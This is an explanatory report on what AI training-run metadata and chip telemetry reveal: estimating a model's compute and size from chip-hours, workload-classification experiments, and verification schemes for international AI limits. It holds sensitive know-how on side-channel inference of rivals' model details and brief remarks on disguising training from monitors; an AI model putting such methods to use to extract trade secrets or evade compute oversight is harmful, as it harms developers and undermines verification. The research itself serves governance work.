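# What AI training-run metadata reveals to competitors, and how to limit it

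## What training-run records contain and who sees them

Training-run metadata records how many chips a large AI computation used, how long they ran, how much power they drew, and when each job started, failed or ended. It does not include the code, the data or the finished model. Data center companies keep these records to bill customers and find broken machines. Governments may come to want them too, because several proposals for limiting AI depend on knowing what large clusters of chips are doing. Competitors could try to use them to work out how large a rival's next model is, how it is designed, how well the work is going and when the model will be released.

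### A sample record

The entry below is a fictional scheduler record, the line that a cluster's scheduling software keeps for each job. Its fields are typical of real records.

```
job          48213
owner        pretraining
chips        16,384 x H100
start        3 Sep 2026  02:00
end          9 Sep 2026  18:00
end state    node failure
continues    48107
```

The owner is the team or account that submitted the job. The H100 is an older Nvidia AI chip that policy papers still commonly use as a unit of computing power. The start and end times are 160 hours apart, so the job used 16,384 × 160, or about 2.6 million, chip-hours. The end state shows that the job stopped because a node, one of the cluster's computers, failed. The last field identifies the earlier job that this one continued.

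Sensors in the hardware meanwhile produce telemetry, a stream of regular readings. Six seconds from a single chip might look like this:

```
time       node    chip   power   busy   memory   temp
04:31:07   n0412   3      688 W   100%   71 GB    66 C
04:31:08   n0412   3      694 W   100%   71 GB    66 C
04:31:09   n0412   3      391 W   100%   71 GB    65 C
04:31:10   n0412   3      690 W   100%   71 GB    66 C
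04:31:11   n0412   3      686 W   100%   71 GB    66 C
04:31:12   n0412   3      388 W   100%   71 GB    65 C
```

Memory is the space that the model and its working data occupy on the chip. Temperature matters mostly to the maintenance staff. "Busy" is the share of time the chip was doing anything, including sending data to other chips. Hardware utilization is the share of its peak calculating speed that a chip achieves. It is usually much lower than the "busy" figure, and can be below half even when a chip is busy all day.

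### How a large run works

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and an architecture, which determines how those numbers combine with an input. Training sets the parameters. Engineers split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), group the tokens into batches and spread each batch over thousands of chips. In each training step, the chips run one batch through the model, measure how wrong its predictions were, calculate how each parameter should change, exchange these results over the network and update the model. Each addition or multiplication counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a large run takes more than 10²⁴ of them.

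The readings above dip every three seconds because the chips calculate less, and so draw less power, while they wait for one another's results. The time between dips is the step period, which is how long one training step takes.

A training run lasts weeks or months on thousands of chips, and something often breaks. Engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a full copy of the model's current state, so that after a failure they can restart from the last one and lose only the work done since. As a result, one training run appears in the log as a series of jobs, including 48107 and 48213. Staff also use checkpoints for short, small evaluation jobs, which give the partly trained model test questions to see whether it is improving. The log records when these tests ran but not their scores.

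*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into four stages: design, when researchers try out architectures and datasets; training; enhancement, when developers refine the trained model on smaller datasets or by reinforcement learning; and deployment, when the model answers requests, which is called inference. The inference load rises and falls with the number of users, whereas a training run tends to go at full power until something stops it.

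### What the host operator already holds

Many AI developers rent their chips, and the company that owns or runs the data center (the host operator) needs some record of their usage to do business. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024, read the privacy policies of large and small providers, and sorted the data they hold by level. Billing records cover the hardware a customer requested and the hours of use, and are hard for the customer to falsify. Hosts also collect cluster-level data on power consumption and network traffic between nodes to keep the service running well. Some collect readings from inside each node, such as how hard the chips' cores and memory are working. Providers normally design their services so that they cannot access customers' code, data or hyperparameters (settings such as the batch size).

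Heim and colleagues' main technical claim, based on this inventory, is that "non-confidential" information, most of which hosts already have, is enough to determine a workload's type, such as training or inference, and how much computation it used. A host can make a rough estimate from the bill alone. A customer who wants tens of thousands of chips on one fast network probably intends to train a large model, and the number of chips multiplied by the rental time sets an upper limit on the size of any single job. Telemetry provides more detail. In 2024 they expected a frontier training run to be recognizable by its number of chips, its fairly constant rate of calculation, its patterns of traffic between nodes and its limited contact with the internet. A customer could disguise a job, but this would probably slow it somewhat.

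The term "non-confidential" accurately distinguishes usage records from customers' code and data, but those records include the type and size of a job, which are among the things a competitor would most like to know. The paper says in a footnote that some kinds of metadata could also expose details of a customer's data. Hosts share some customer and usage records with other companies for fraud prevention and marketing, and with governments that make an enforceable request. Some hosts also train their own models in competition with their customers. A developer that runs its own data centers has no outside host to worry about.

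### Why governments might collect such records

The case for putting inspectors into data centers rests mostly on computing power being easier to find and count than data or ideas. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that the computing resources needed for frontier training have roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and that resources on that scale take up large, visible facilities.

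Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty on this basis in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. Their treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have exceeded the limit. To prevent secret training, the treaty would also forbid clusters larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many modest operations. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities, and would first establish whether the chips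 were training a new model or running an existing one. To check a FLOP limit, inspectors would need to know how many chips a job used and for how long, so the scheduler record is an obvious piece of evidence. The paper lists leaks of sensitive information among the plan's drawbacks.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the inspector two tasks, checking that a data center's declarations are accurate and checking that they omit no large job. In one example, the data center declares its large users and how much computation each used. They treat confidentiality as a condition of any workable scheme, but they chiefly mean protecting models, data and code. The inspector would still receive the list of who used how much computation, since checking it is part of the task.

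Sources disagree about how detailed training-run records must be. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log the owner, chip type, time window and chip-hours of every workload, plus the code and datasets for research jobs. Each company would publish its totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, likely errors and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that do not advance AI capabilities. A third-party auditor would verify the disclosure, but the log itself would stay unpublished. In one sample disclosure, 64% of a company's computation goes to research that makes AI more capable and 19% to serving customers. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that totals such as a model's training FLOP, or the ratio of training to inference, are not enough to expose covert development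 by a state. If that is right, inspectors would need records of individual jobs, which would increase the risk to commercial secrets.

As of early December 2026, none of this has been put into practice. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September has not become law. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and the agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) set the bill amid calls from industry and government for a pause. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, from July, recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, and a summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), gives its target as tracking 98.5% of chips through audited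 sites. The tools for verifying such limits are less advanced than the plans. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise, judges that a treaty signed now would probably mean switching data centers off and relying on inspectors and satellites. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, sees interest moving toward schemes that only check that chips run permitted models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) offers one possible component, a cryptographic proof of which model produced a response. Leaks of training records are mainly a problem for schemes that let training continue under a limit, since a complete ban on training would leave few records to leak.

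### What each observer can see

What an inspector sees depends on the agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a simple arrangement in which visitors count chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave the building. Baker and colleagues consider more complex arrangements, with devices that intercept the data passing between chips and sensors that measure the chips' power, though many of these devices do not yet exist or have not been seriously tested. In a laboratory test of one kind of sensor, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU, the most common type of AI chip. A program that had learned only from recordings of permitted work caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds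 and one false alarm in 8.8 hours. It could fail without warning if the operator slipped some training into those recordings.

The electricity supplier sees less detail. The 16,384 chips of job 48213 draw nearly 10 megawatts, but the meter measures that load together with the cooling and every other job on the site. In the European Union, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must also report their energy use and data traffic every year.

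The public mostly depends on estimates. Epoch AI, a research institute, maintains a dataset of GPU clusters with their location, hardware type, performance, and estimated cost and power draw. Developers disclose little about their hardware. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* recommends that they make training and inference hardware a standard part of each model's documentation.

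| Observer | What it can see | Level of detail | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host operator | Customer, chip type and number, hours of use, job status, power, network traffic; at some hosts, readings from each chip | Single job and node, sometimes single chip | At the start and end of each job; telemetry every few seconds or minutes |
| Inspector | Whatever the agreement grants: chip counts, camera images, declared jobs, power or network readings | From the whole site down to a single chip | From occasional visits to continuous monitoring |
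| Electricity supplier | Power that the site draws | Whole site or one supply line, with all jobs and customers merged | Commonly every 15 to 60 minutes for billing; faster where the grid has extra monitors |
| Public | Location, hardware type, estimated performance, cost and power; whatever developers announce | Whole cluster, largely estimates | Irregularly, as new evidence appears |

The host therefore sees the most in the ordinary course of business. An inspector could see as much, but only under rules that nobody has adopted yet.

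### What firms keep secret, and why it is worth money

Developers of the leading commercial models generally withhold their parameter counts, the size and length of the training run, the makeup of the data and the methods that made training efficient. Scher and colleagues charted the computation behind notable models but had confident estimates for only some, because so little is public.

The methods are probably the most valuable item on that list. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), calls them algorithmic insights, meaning new techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Among language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a firm whose methods are a year ahead can match its rival's model with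 about a third of the computation. A leak could wipe out an advantage that took years and billions of dollars to build.

Insights are also hard to keep secret. A firm can lock down the servers that hold a model's weights, but an insight may be compact enough to leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted specialists, who rated human spying and weak internal procedures as highly feasible routes for attackers at every skill level. A firm whose employees talk freely may lose more information through them than through its job logs.

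A scheduler record doesn't describe a training technique, but it may show the technique's effect. A competitor who knew how many chip-hours a model took to train, and could test the model after its release, could estimate how efficiently the firm had trained it. Unusually high efficiency would suggest that a better method exists, and telemetry might hint at where to look for it. The RAND figures cover the value of the insight itself and don't measure how much of it a log could reveal.

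Knowing the scale and timing of a rival's training run has a more ordinary commercial value. A firm that expects a rival to release a larger model in March can launch its own model earlier, cut prices or order chips sooner. The information loses much of this value once the rival releases the model.

A competitor reading records like job 48213 would want answers to four questions:

- How much computation is going into the model, and what does that imply about its parameters and training data?
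- What architecture does it have? In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, only some of the parameters, the active parameters, take part in processing each token.
- Is the training run advancing on schedule, or are its engineers struggling with failures and changes of plan?
- When will training end, and how soon afterwards will customers get the model?

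## Estimating a model's scale from chip-hours

Estimating a model's scale takes less information than answering the other three questions. A rental bill and the chip's data sheet are enough to roughly estimate the training computation. Estimating the number of parameters from that figure also requires a guess about how the developer divided the computation between a bigger model and more data. For recent models, the standard guess can be wrong by a factor of ten.

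### From chip-hours to computation

Training computation, C, is a simple product:

C = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × hardware utilization

Job 48213 ran 16,384 H100s for 160 hours, or 576,000 seconds. NVIDIA puts the H100's peak at 989 trillion FLOP per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. If an observer assumes 40% utilization, the job performed

16,384 × 576,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

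To get the total for the whole training run, the observer would follow the "continues" field from one job to the next and add up the chip-hours of every job in the series.

Utilization is the only one of the four factors that the observer has to guess, and any error in it changes the estimate proportionally. If the observer assumes 40% but the chips achieved 20%, the estimate is twice the true value. A host could narrow the guess considerably by reading the activity counters inside each chip, but not from billing records alone.

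### From computation to parameters

Another way to reach C is to count the operations the model needs. For each token, the chips multiply each active parameter by some value and add the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to change that parameter takes roughly four more. With N active parameters and D training tokens,

C ≈ 6ND.

*Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of training emissions, adds a correction to the 6ND formula for the work of routing tokens to experts in mixture-of-experts models. The formula also omits part of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. That error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA's full count of operations for an 8,192-token sequence is 9% higher than 6ND.

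The formula has two unknowns, so C alone cannot determine them. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compares two DeepMind models trained with the same amount of computation. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. An observer who knew only C could not have told the two apart, even though Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test.

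Before building Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 smaller models to find the best use of a fixed amount of computation. They concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N gives C ≈ 120N², and so

N ≈ √(C/120).

Because of the square root, overestimating C by a factor of two makes N only 41% too high. But the rule works only if the developer followed it. For Gopher, it gives 69 billion parameters, a quarter of the true number.

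### Checking the method on three models

The method can only be tested on models whose makers published the true values. In each case below, the observer knows the chip type and chip-hours and assumes 40% utilization.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but the same BF16 peak. The chip-hour estimate is therefore 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 3.3 × 10²⁴. The chip-hour estimate is 15% higher, and the two would match if utilization were 35%.

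The rule of 20 tokens per parameter then introduces a large error. It gives 178 billion parameters, nearly five times the active number and well below the total of 671 billion. An observer who knew that DeepSeek had used 400 tokens per active parameter would have estimated 40 billion, which is close to the active number.

The match on computation also helps check DeepSeek's published figures, which some people doubted, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions. Since 35% is an ordinary utilization, the hours, parameters and tokens are at least consistent with one another. However, the figures cover only the official training run and exclude DeepSeek's earlier research and trial runs, which a host's bill would have included.

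For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta reports 30.84 million H100-hours. At 40% utilization, that is 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.8 × 10²⁵. The two reported figures again imply 35% utilization. Meta measured 38–43% during training, so the chip-hour total probably includes restarts and other overhead. The rule gives 605 billion parameters, about 1.5 times the actual 405 billion.

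Llama is close to the best case for the method. It has no experts, so all its parameters are active, and Meta was trying to make it compute-optimal. But Meta fitted a rule to its own data and got an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. Using 41 instead of 20 lowers the estimate to 423 billion parameters. A rival that correctly guesses that a developer is aiming for compute-optimal training may still not know which ratio of tokens to parameters the developer considers optimal.

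Reflection's open model, Beam, is a more current test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 21.9 days of pretraining on 6,144 GB300s, or 3.23 million chip-hours. Reflection gives each chip's BF16 peak as 2,250 trillion FLOP per second, so the 40% assumption produces an estimate of 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The true figure is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, less than a third of that. Applying the rule to this overestimate gives 295 billion parameters, but Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters.

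| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 2.66 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) | 3.23 million (GB300) |
| Computation, assuming 40% utilization | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.05 × 10²⁵ |
| Computation from 6ND | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Utilization that reconciles the two | 35% | 35% | 13% |
| Parameters by the 20-token rule | 178 billion | 605 billion | 295 billion |
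| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 23.4 billion |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion | 501 billion |
| Tokens by the 20-token rule | 3.6 trillion | 12.1 trillion | 5.9 trillion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 23.8 trillion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 400 | 39 | 1,017 |

DeepSeek-V3 and Beam used the same amount of pretraining compute to within 2%, but Beam has about a third fewer active parameters and was trained on 60% more data. Even a perfect measurement of pretraining compute would not have distinguished them.

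Regulators use the same arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), and its provider must document how it estimated the computation. An annex by the European Commission (2025) covers both methods, calling them "hardware-based" and "architecture-based". PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the permitted error is 30%. The estimates for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama would fall within that margin. Beam's estimate would put its pretraining just over the threshold, when it actually used a third of that computation. Reflection knows its own utilization and would not make this mistake, but an inspector working from chip-hours might.

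### Why newer models are harder to size

Part of Beam's low figure comes from interruptions. Its chips reached 21% utilization when training ran smoothly and averaged 18% once Reflection counted the slow periods after restarts. Only 77% of the elapsed time went into work that survived in the final model. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives about 14%, close to the 13% in the table. A careful observer could subtract some of this lost time using scheduler records, which show when jobs stopped and restarted.

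The mixture-of-experts design also lowers utilization, because chips must keep sending tokens to the chips that hold the right experts. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) measured this effect in about 100 matched comparisons. Models with 4, 16 and 32 experts took 1.17, 1.44 and 1.69 times as many chip-hours as equivalent models without experts, and average utilization fell from 35.7% to 22.0%. The tested models had well under a billion parameters, so the exact ratios may not carry over to a model like Beam, but the direction of the effect probably does. An observer who can't tell whether a model has experts therefore doesn't know which utilization to assume.

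A larger error comes from assuming the wrong ratio of data to parameters. The 20-token rule minimizes a model's error for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that developers train small models far past the compute-optimal point to make them cheaper to run. Across 15 open models listed in *ÜberWeb* (2026), the ratio ranges from 125 to about 24,000 tokens per active parameter. Most of those models are small, but large models can also be far from the rule. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) describe training a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, on 17 trillion tokens, or about 1,300 tokens per active parameter. Even if a competitor knew exactly how much computation the training used, the rule would give an estimate of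 105 billion active parameters, eight times the actual number.

Meta found that the larger the computing budget, the less a model's performance depended on the exact balance between parameters and data. A developer can therefore depart from the optimum and choose its model's size for commercial reasons, such as the price it wants to charge, and a rival can't work out that size from C.

Number formats add further uncertainty, because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. NVIDIA gives the H100 a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second in FP8, an 8-bit format, which is twice the BF16 figure. DeepSeek-V3 did much of its training in FP8. An observer who knew this and applied 40% to the higher peak would have estimated 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than double the true figure. Using the BF16 peak happened to give a closer estimate. Researchers are now testing 4-bit training. *UE5M3 FP4 Block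 Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes experiments that trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 188.7 billion tokens and kept some layers in 16 bits. When a run mixes formats like this, no single peak applies to the whole run.

Reinforcement learning causes the most confusion for an observer who sees only total chip-hours. In this stage the model attempts many tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to favor the successful ones. Producing the attempts is inference. Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s for about four weeks of reinforcement learning, or roughly 7 million chip-hours, more than twice what it used for pretraining. For every chip that updated the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 chips generated attempts, so at most about a fifth of the chips were updating the model. Two years earlier, DeepSeek-V3 used only 5,000 chip-hours,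 or 0.2% of its total, for everything after pretraining and the extension to longer texts.

An observer who pooled the chip-hours from Beam's pretraining and reinforcement learning, assumed 40% utilization and applied the rule would estimate 527 billion parameters. That is 22 times the number of active parameters, and close to the total of 501 billion only by coincidence. To avoid this mistake, the observer would need to separate training from inference, which requires telemetry or informative job names.

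### Facts that would narrow the estimate

A good independent clue to N or D would help more than a better measurement of utilization. Memory use in a telemetry log is a weak clue because it mostly reflects working data and how engineers have spread the model over the chips. Beam's training software stores a 4-byte copy of each parameter, and its optimizer, the routine that updates the parameters, keeps two more 4-byte running values for each. That makes 12 bytes per parameter, or about 6 terabytes in all. Spread evenly over 6,144 chips, this is 1 gigabyte per chip, a tiny part of what a GB300 can hold.

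The size of a checkpoint is better evidence because it includes these stored values but not the working data. A host that also supplied the storage and saw that each checkpoint took up 6 terabytes could divide by 12 bytes per parameter to get 500 billion parameters. Developers store different numbers of bytes per parameter, so the divisor is a guess, but the plausible range is fairly narrow. The result is the total number of parameters, which equals N for a model without experts, so the observer could use it to calculate D. For a mixture-of-experts model, the number of active parameters would remain unknown.

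The step period, which may be visible in power readings, gives a different combination, N multiplied by the batch size. The computation in one training step is 6 × N × the number of tokens in a batch, and it equals chips × peak × utilization × step period. Llama's 16,384 chips each achieved 400 trillion FLOP per second on batches of 16 million tokens, which implies a step of about six seconds. An observer who timed the steps would still need the batch size to find N. Hosts normally can't see that setting, and it varies widely. Beam used 50 million tokens per batch, and Sirovatka and colleagues raised theirs to 134 million partway through training. Depending on which of these three batch sizes the observer assumed, their estimate of Llama's parameter count could range from 48 billion to 405 billion.

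Once the model is on sale, anyone can see its price and measure its speed. Both depend partly on the number of active parameters, which largely determines how much computation each token takes. Speed alone is a poor guide, because the same model can run at very different speeds on different hardware. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) calculates a theoretical limit of 67 tokens per second for that model on chips joined by a standard 400-gigabit network, and about 1,200 on a rack with much faster links. Predicting an extra token at each step also made the model 1.8 times as fast in practice.

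Price has a similar weakness, because it includes whatever profit or subsidy the seller chooses. But a firm can't sell far below cost indefinitely, so the price puts a loose upper limit on the model's size. If price and speed together narrowed N to within a factor of three, they would give a better estimate than the 20-token rule did for DeepSeek-V3 or Beam. The rival could then use the chip-hours to estimate D, though only after the model is released.

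These estimates don't measure how good the model will be. DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth of the chip-hours of Llama 3.1 405B, on chips that were no better, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* rates its performance as comparable or superior. A rival that predicted quality from chip-hours would have badly underestimated DeepSeek.

### What outsiders can already estimate

Some information about scale is public before any record leaks. Epoch AI looks for large data centers in news reports and satellite images, then studies permits and company disclosures. According to its *Methodology*, it uses this evidence in models that estimate each site's power capacity, computing capacity and cost. Cooling equipment is especially useful because it is visible from above and its size indicates how much heat the chips will produce.

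The estimates are specific to individual sites, including future ones. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a page updated in September 2026, estimates one Nebraska site's computing capacity at the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, its power for computing equipment at 237 megawatts and its cost at $9 billion. It also names four types of Google chips that the site probably contains and projects that capacity will more than quadruple by the third quarter of 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projects that a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which had no working capacity at the time of writing, will reach the equivalent of 4.2 million H100s in late 2028.

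When Epoch AI launched its database, the 13 large American sites in it held only about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI's timeline also conflicts with that of SemiAnalysis, a research firm. Epoch AI lists Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, as the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. Companies evidently still find such estimates worth buying, since SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model for forecasting and business intelligence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

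All of these estimates measure a site's capacity. Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one that may be used for experiments, training or serving customers, and it marks Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as speculative. If the whole site trained a single model for 90 days at 40% utilization, it could deliver about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It could instead repeat DeepSeek-V3's pretraining in about 12 hours and spend the remaining time answering users' questions, and a satellite image would look the same in both cases.

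The host's private billing and scheduler records remove most of that ambiguity because they tie a specific number of chips to one customer, one job and particular dates. A rival who had them could estimate the computation used in an actual training run, rather than just a ceiling of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Judging by the three models above, an estimate of pretraining computation would probably be within a factor of about three of the true figure.

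## Experiments that identify workloads and architectures from telemetry

Chip-hours roughly indicate how much computation a run used, but not how much of it was training, whether the model is a mixture of experts or how many layers (successive stages of processing) it has. Telemetry might reveal these details. Several research groups have tested this in much the same way. They run models whose details they know, record the power draw or another signal, and train a program, called a classifier, to recognize which patterns belong to which model or task. They then test the classifier on recordings they held back.

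If the held-out recordings come from models the classifier was trained on, the test only measures whether it can recognize those models again. A rival's unreleased model would not be in the training data, so testing on models left out of training is closer to the real problem.

### Training or inference

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the slowest readings in these experiments, taken once a second from nine counters built into NVIDIA's chips: power, temperature, how busy the chip and its memory were, memory used, two clock speeds, and the traffic to and from the host computer. The 1,404 runs used nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a generation newer than the H100. The undisguised training runs ranged from small image classifiers to language models of 70 billion parameters, on up to eight chips. The other runs covered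 inference, with models as large as DeepSeek-V3, and unrelated work such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy on held-out runs. They report this result for undisguised work, but their abstract gives the same figure for the whole collection, which includes 421 runs of disguised training. The classifier missed 1.1% of the training and misclassified 3.1% of the other work as training.

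At those error rates, if only one job in twenty on a cluster were training, over a third of the jobs the classifier flagged would be false alarms. Watching each job for longer might not help much, because thirty seconds of readings gave almost the same accuracy as five seconds.

The classifier also needs training data from similar hardware. Accuracy stayed above 90% when it was trained on one type of data center chip and tested on another, but often fell below 50% when it was trained on consumer chips and tested on data center chips. A host operator could easily avoid this problem by recording training data on its own machines.

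Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a much faster signal from a single chip. They clamped a current probe around the power cable of an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and made five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second. They tested 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, including some mixture-of-experts models. They recorded each model ten times running inference and ten times running each of three kinds of training. Together with recordings of 25 workloads unrelated to AI, they had 930 undisguised recordings. A classifier sorted these into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, without having trained on any of the language models it was tested on. Cutting the sampling rate by a factor of 256 made little difference.

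The optimizer update is the main sign that a workload is training rather than inference. A training step has three phases: the forward pass (running a batch through the model), the backward pass (working out how to change each parameter) and the optimizer update (making those changes). Inference uses only forward passes.

The first two phases are mostly large matrix multiplications, which use each number fetched from memory many times. The update does only a few calculations for each parameter, but the chip must fetch the parameter's current value, the proposed change and the optimizer's running values, then write the results back. The calculating units spend most of this phase waiting for memory, so power dips. This dip occurs once per training step, and inference has no similar dip.

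Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete update, which helped the classifier. Llama 3.1 405B took about six seconds per step, so a five-second recording of that run could have missed the update. A host that recorded continuously would not have this problem.

Kimpson later tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on new recordings from the same type of chip. The new recordings included prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads a prompt before answering. Prefill keeps the chip's compute units busy, as training does. One classifier misclassified 2.4% of the prefill recordings as training, and the other misclassified all of them. The two groups sampled and filtered the current differently, which may account for some of the errors. Even so, a classifier that scores well on one laboratory's recordings evidently won't always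 score well on another's.

A host can usually recognize the largest pretraining runs as training from the number of chips alone. The classifiers would be more useful for a mixed workload such as Beam's reinforcement learning, in which most of the chips were running inference. A host that could tell which chips were training could avoid counting the inference chips' hours as training. Neither study's breakdown of its training runs includes reinforcement learning, so this use is plausible but undemonstrated.

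### Picking a model from a list

Early work on identifying architectures came from people who wanted to run clusters more efficiently. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released data from 3,430 training jobs and invited others to identify the models. The jobs covered 26 architectures, mostly for image recognition but including two small language models. Seven sensors recorded each GPU's utilization, memory, temperature and power about nine times a second for a minute.

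Tang and colleagues trained classifiers on 80% of the recordings and tested them on the other 20%. The best one identified the right architecture 93% of the time. It used only 28 numbers per recording, which described how much each sensor varied and how the sensors varied together. With data from just the first minute of a job, the best score was 83%, probably because loading data looks much the same for every model.

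The 93% may be too high. A job that used several GPUs produced a recording for each, and Tang and colleagues don't report keeping all of a job's recordings together in either the training set or the test set. If they divided a job's recordings between the two, some test recordings were near-duplicates of training recordings. The test also included only architectures already on the list.

Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, recorded only power and temperature, about seven times a second, from the same kind of built-in telemetry that Rahman and Tajdari used. They made 100 two-minute recordings of each model running inference on an A40, an older data center GPU, again with an 80/20 split.

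One experiment used nine transformers, the type of network behind current language models, built for the test with varying numbers of layers and attention heads. Attention heads are the parallel units that relate tokens to one another. The classifier always identified the number of heads correctly. Among the four models that had 16 heads and differed only in number of layers, it identified the right model 96% of the time. A second experiment used eight published language models with up to about 3 billion parameters. The classifier identified the model's family correctly 89% of the time on average. In two of the families, it then identified the exact model every time.

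The perfect scores come from very short lists of candidate models. One of those two families had only two members, with 12 and 24 layers, so a model with 18 layers would have been labeled as one or the other. The signal was still robust when another program ran on the same chip. The score for families held at 89%, and the scores for exact models fell only to 92% and 87%.

Other counters carry similar information. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reviews several such experiments, including one in which a customer identified the language model of another customer on the same chip from traffic between the chip and its host computer. *NVBleed* (2025) describes a rare test on training across several chips, which used counters of traffic between the chips to tell apart small models, such as networks that read handwritten digits, on two, four or eight GPUs.

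For estimating scale, the most useful architectural fact may be whether a model is a mixture of experts, because that affects which utilization an observer should assume. *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (2026) scores training jobs on how well they maintain their speed when an operator limits their chips' power, with higher scores meaning less speed lost. The median score was 1.27 for models without experts, compared with 1.43 for mixture-of-experts models in pretraining and 2.10 in fine-tuning. The scores also correlated with telemetry from the same jobs at full power, so an observer might not need to limit power at all. But an observer can't determine from the difference between medians how often they would classify a single job correctly, and the gap in pretraining is small.

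### Reconstructing an unfamiliar model

A list of known designs is little help in identifying one that nobody outside the company has seen. To reconstruct such a design, an observer has to distinguish its individual layers, which requires much more frequent readings.

In *DeepTheft*, Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023) read a processor's built-in energy counter 1,000 times a second during inference. They trained their system on 10,000 architectures and tested it on 1,152 new ones, including networks 152 layers deep. It recovered the sequence of layers with 99.75% accuracy. However, the new architectures belonged to established families, and the models ran on CPUs, general-purpose processors that do far fewer calculations at once than an AI chip.

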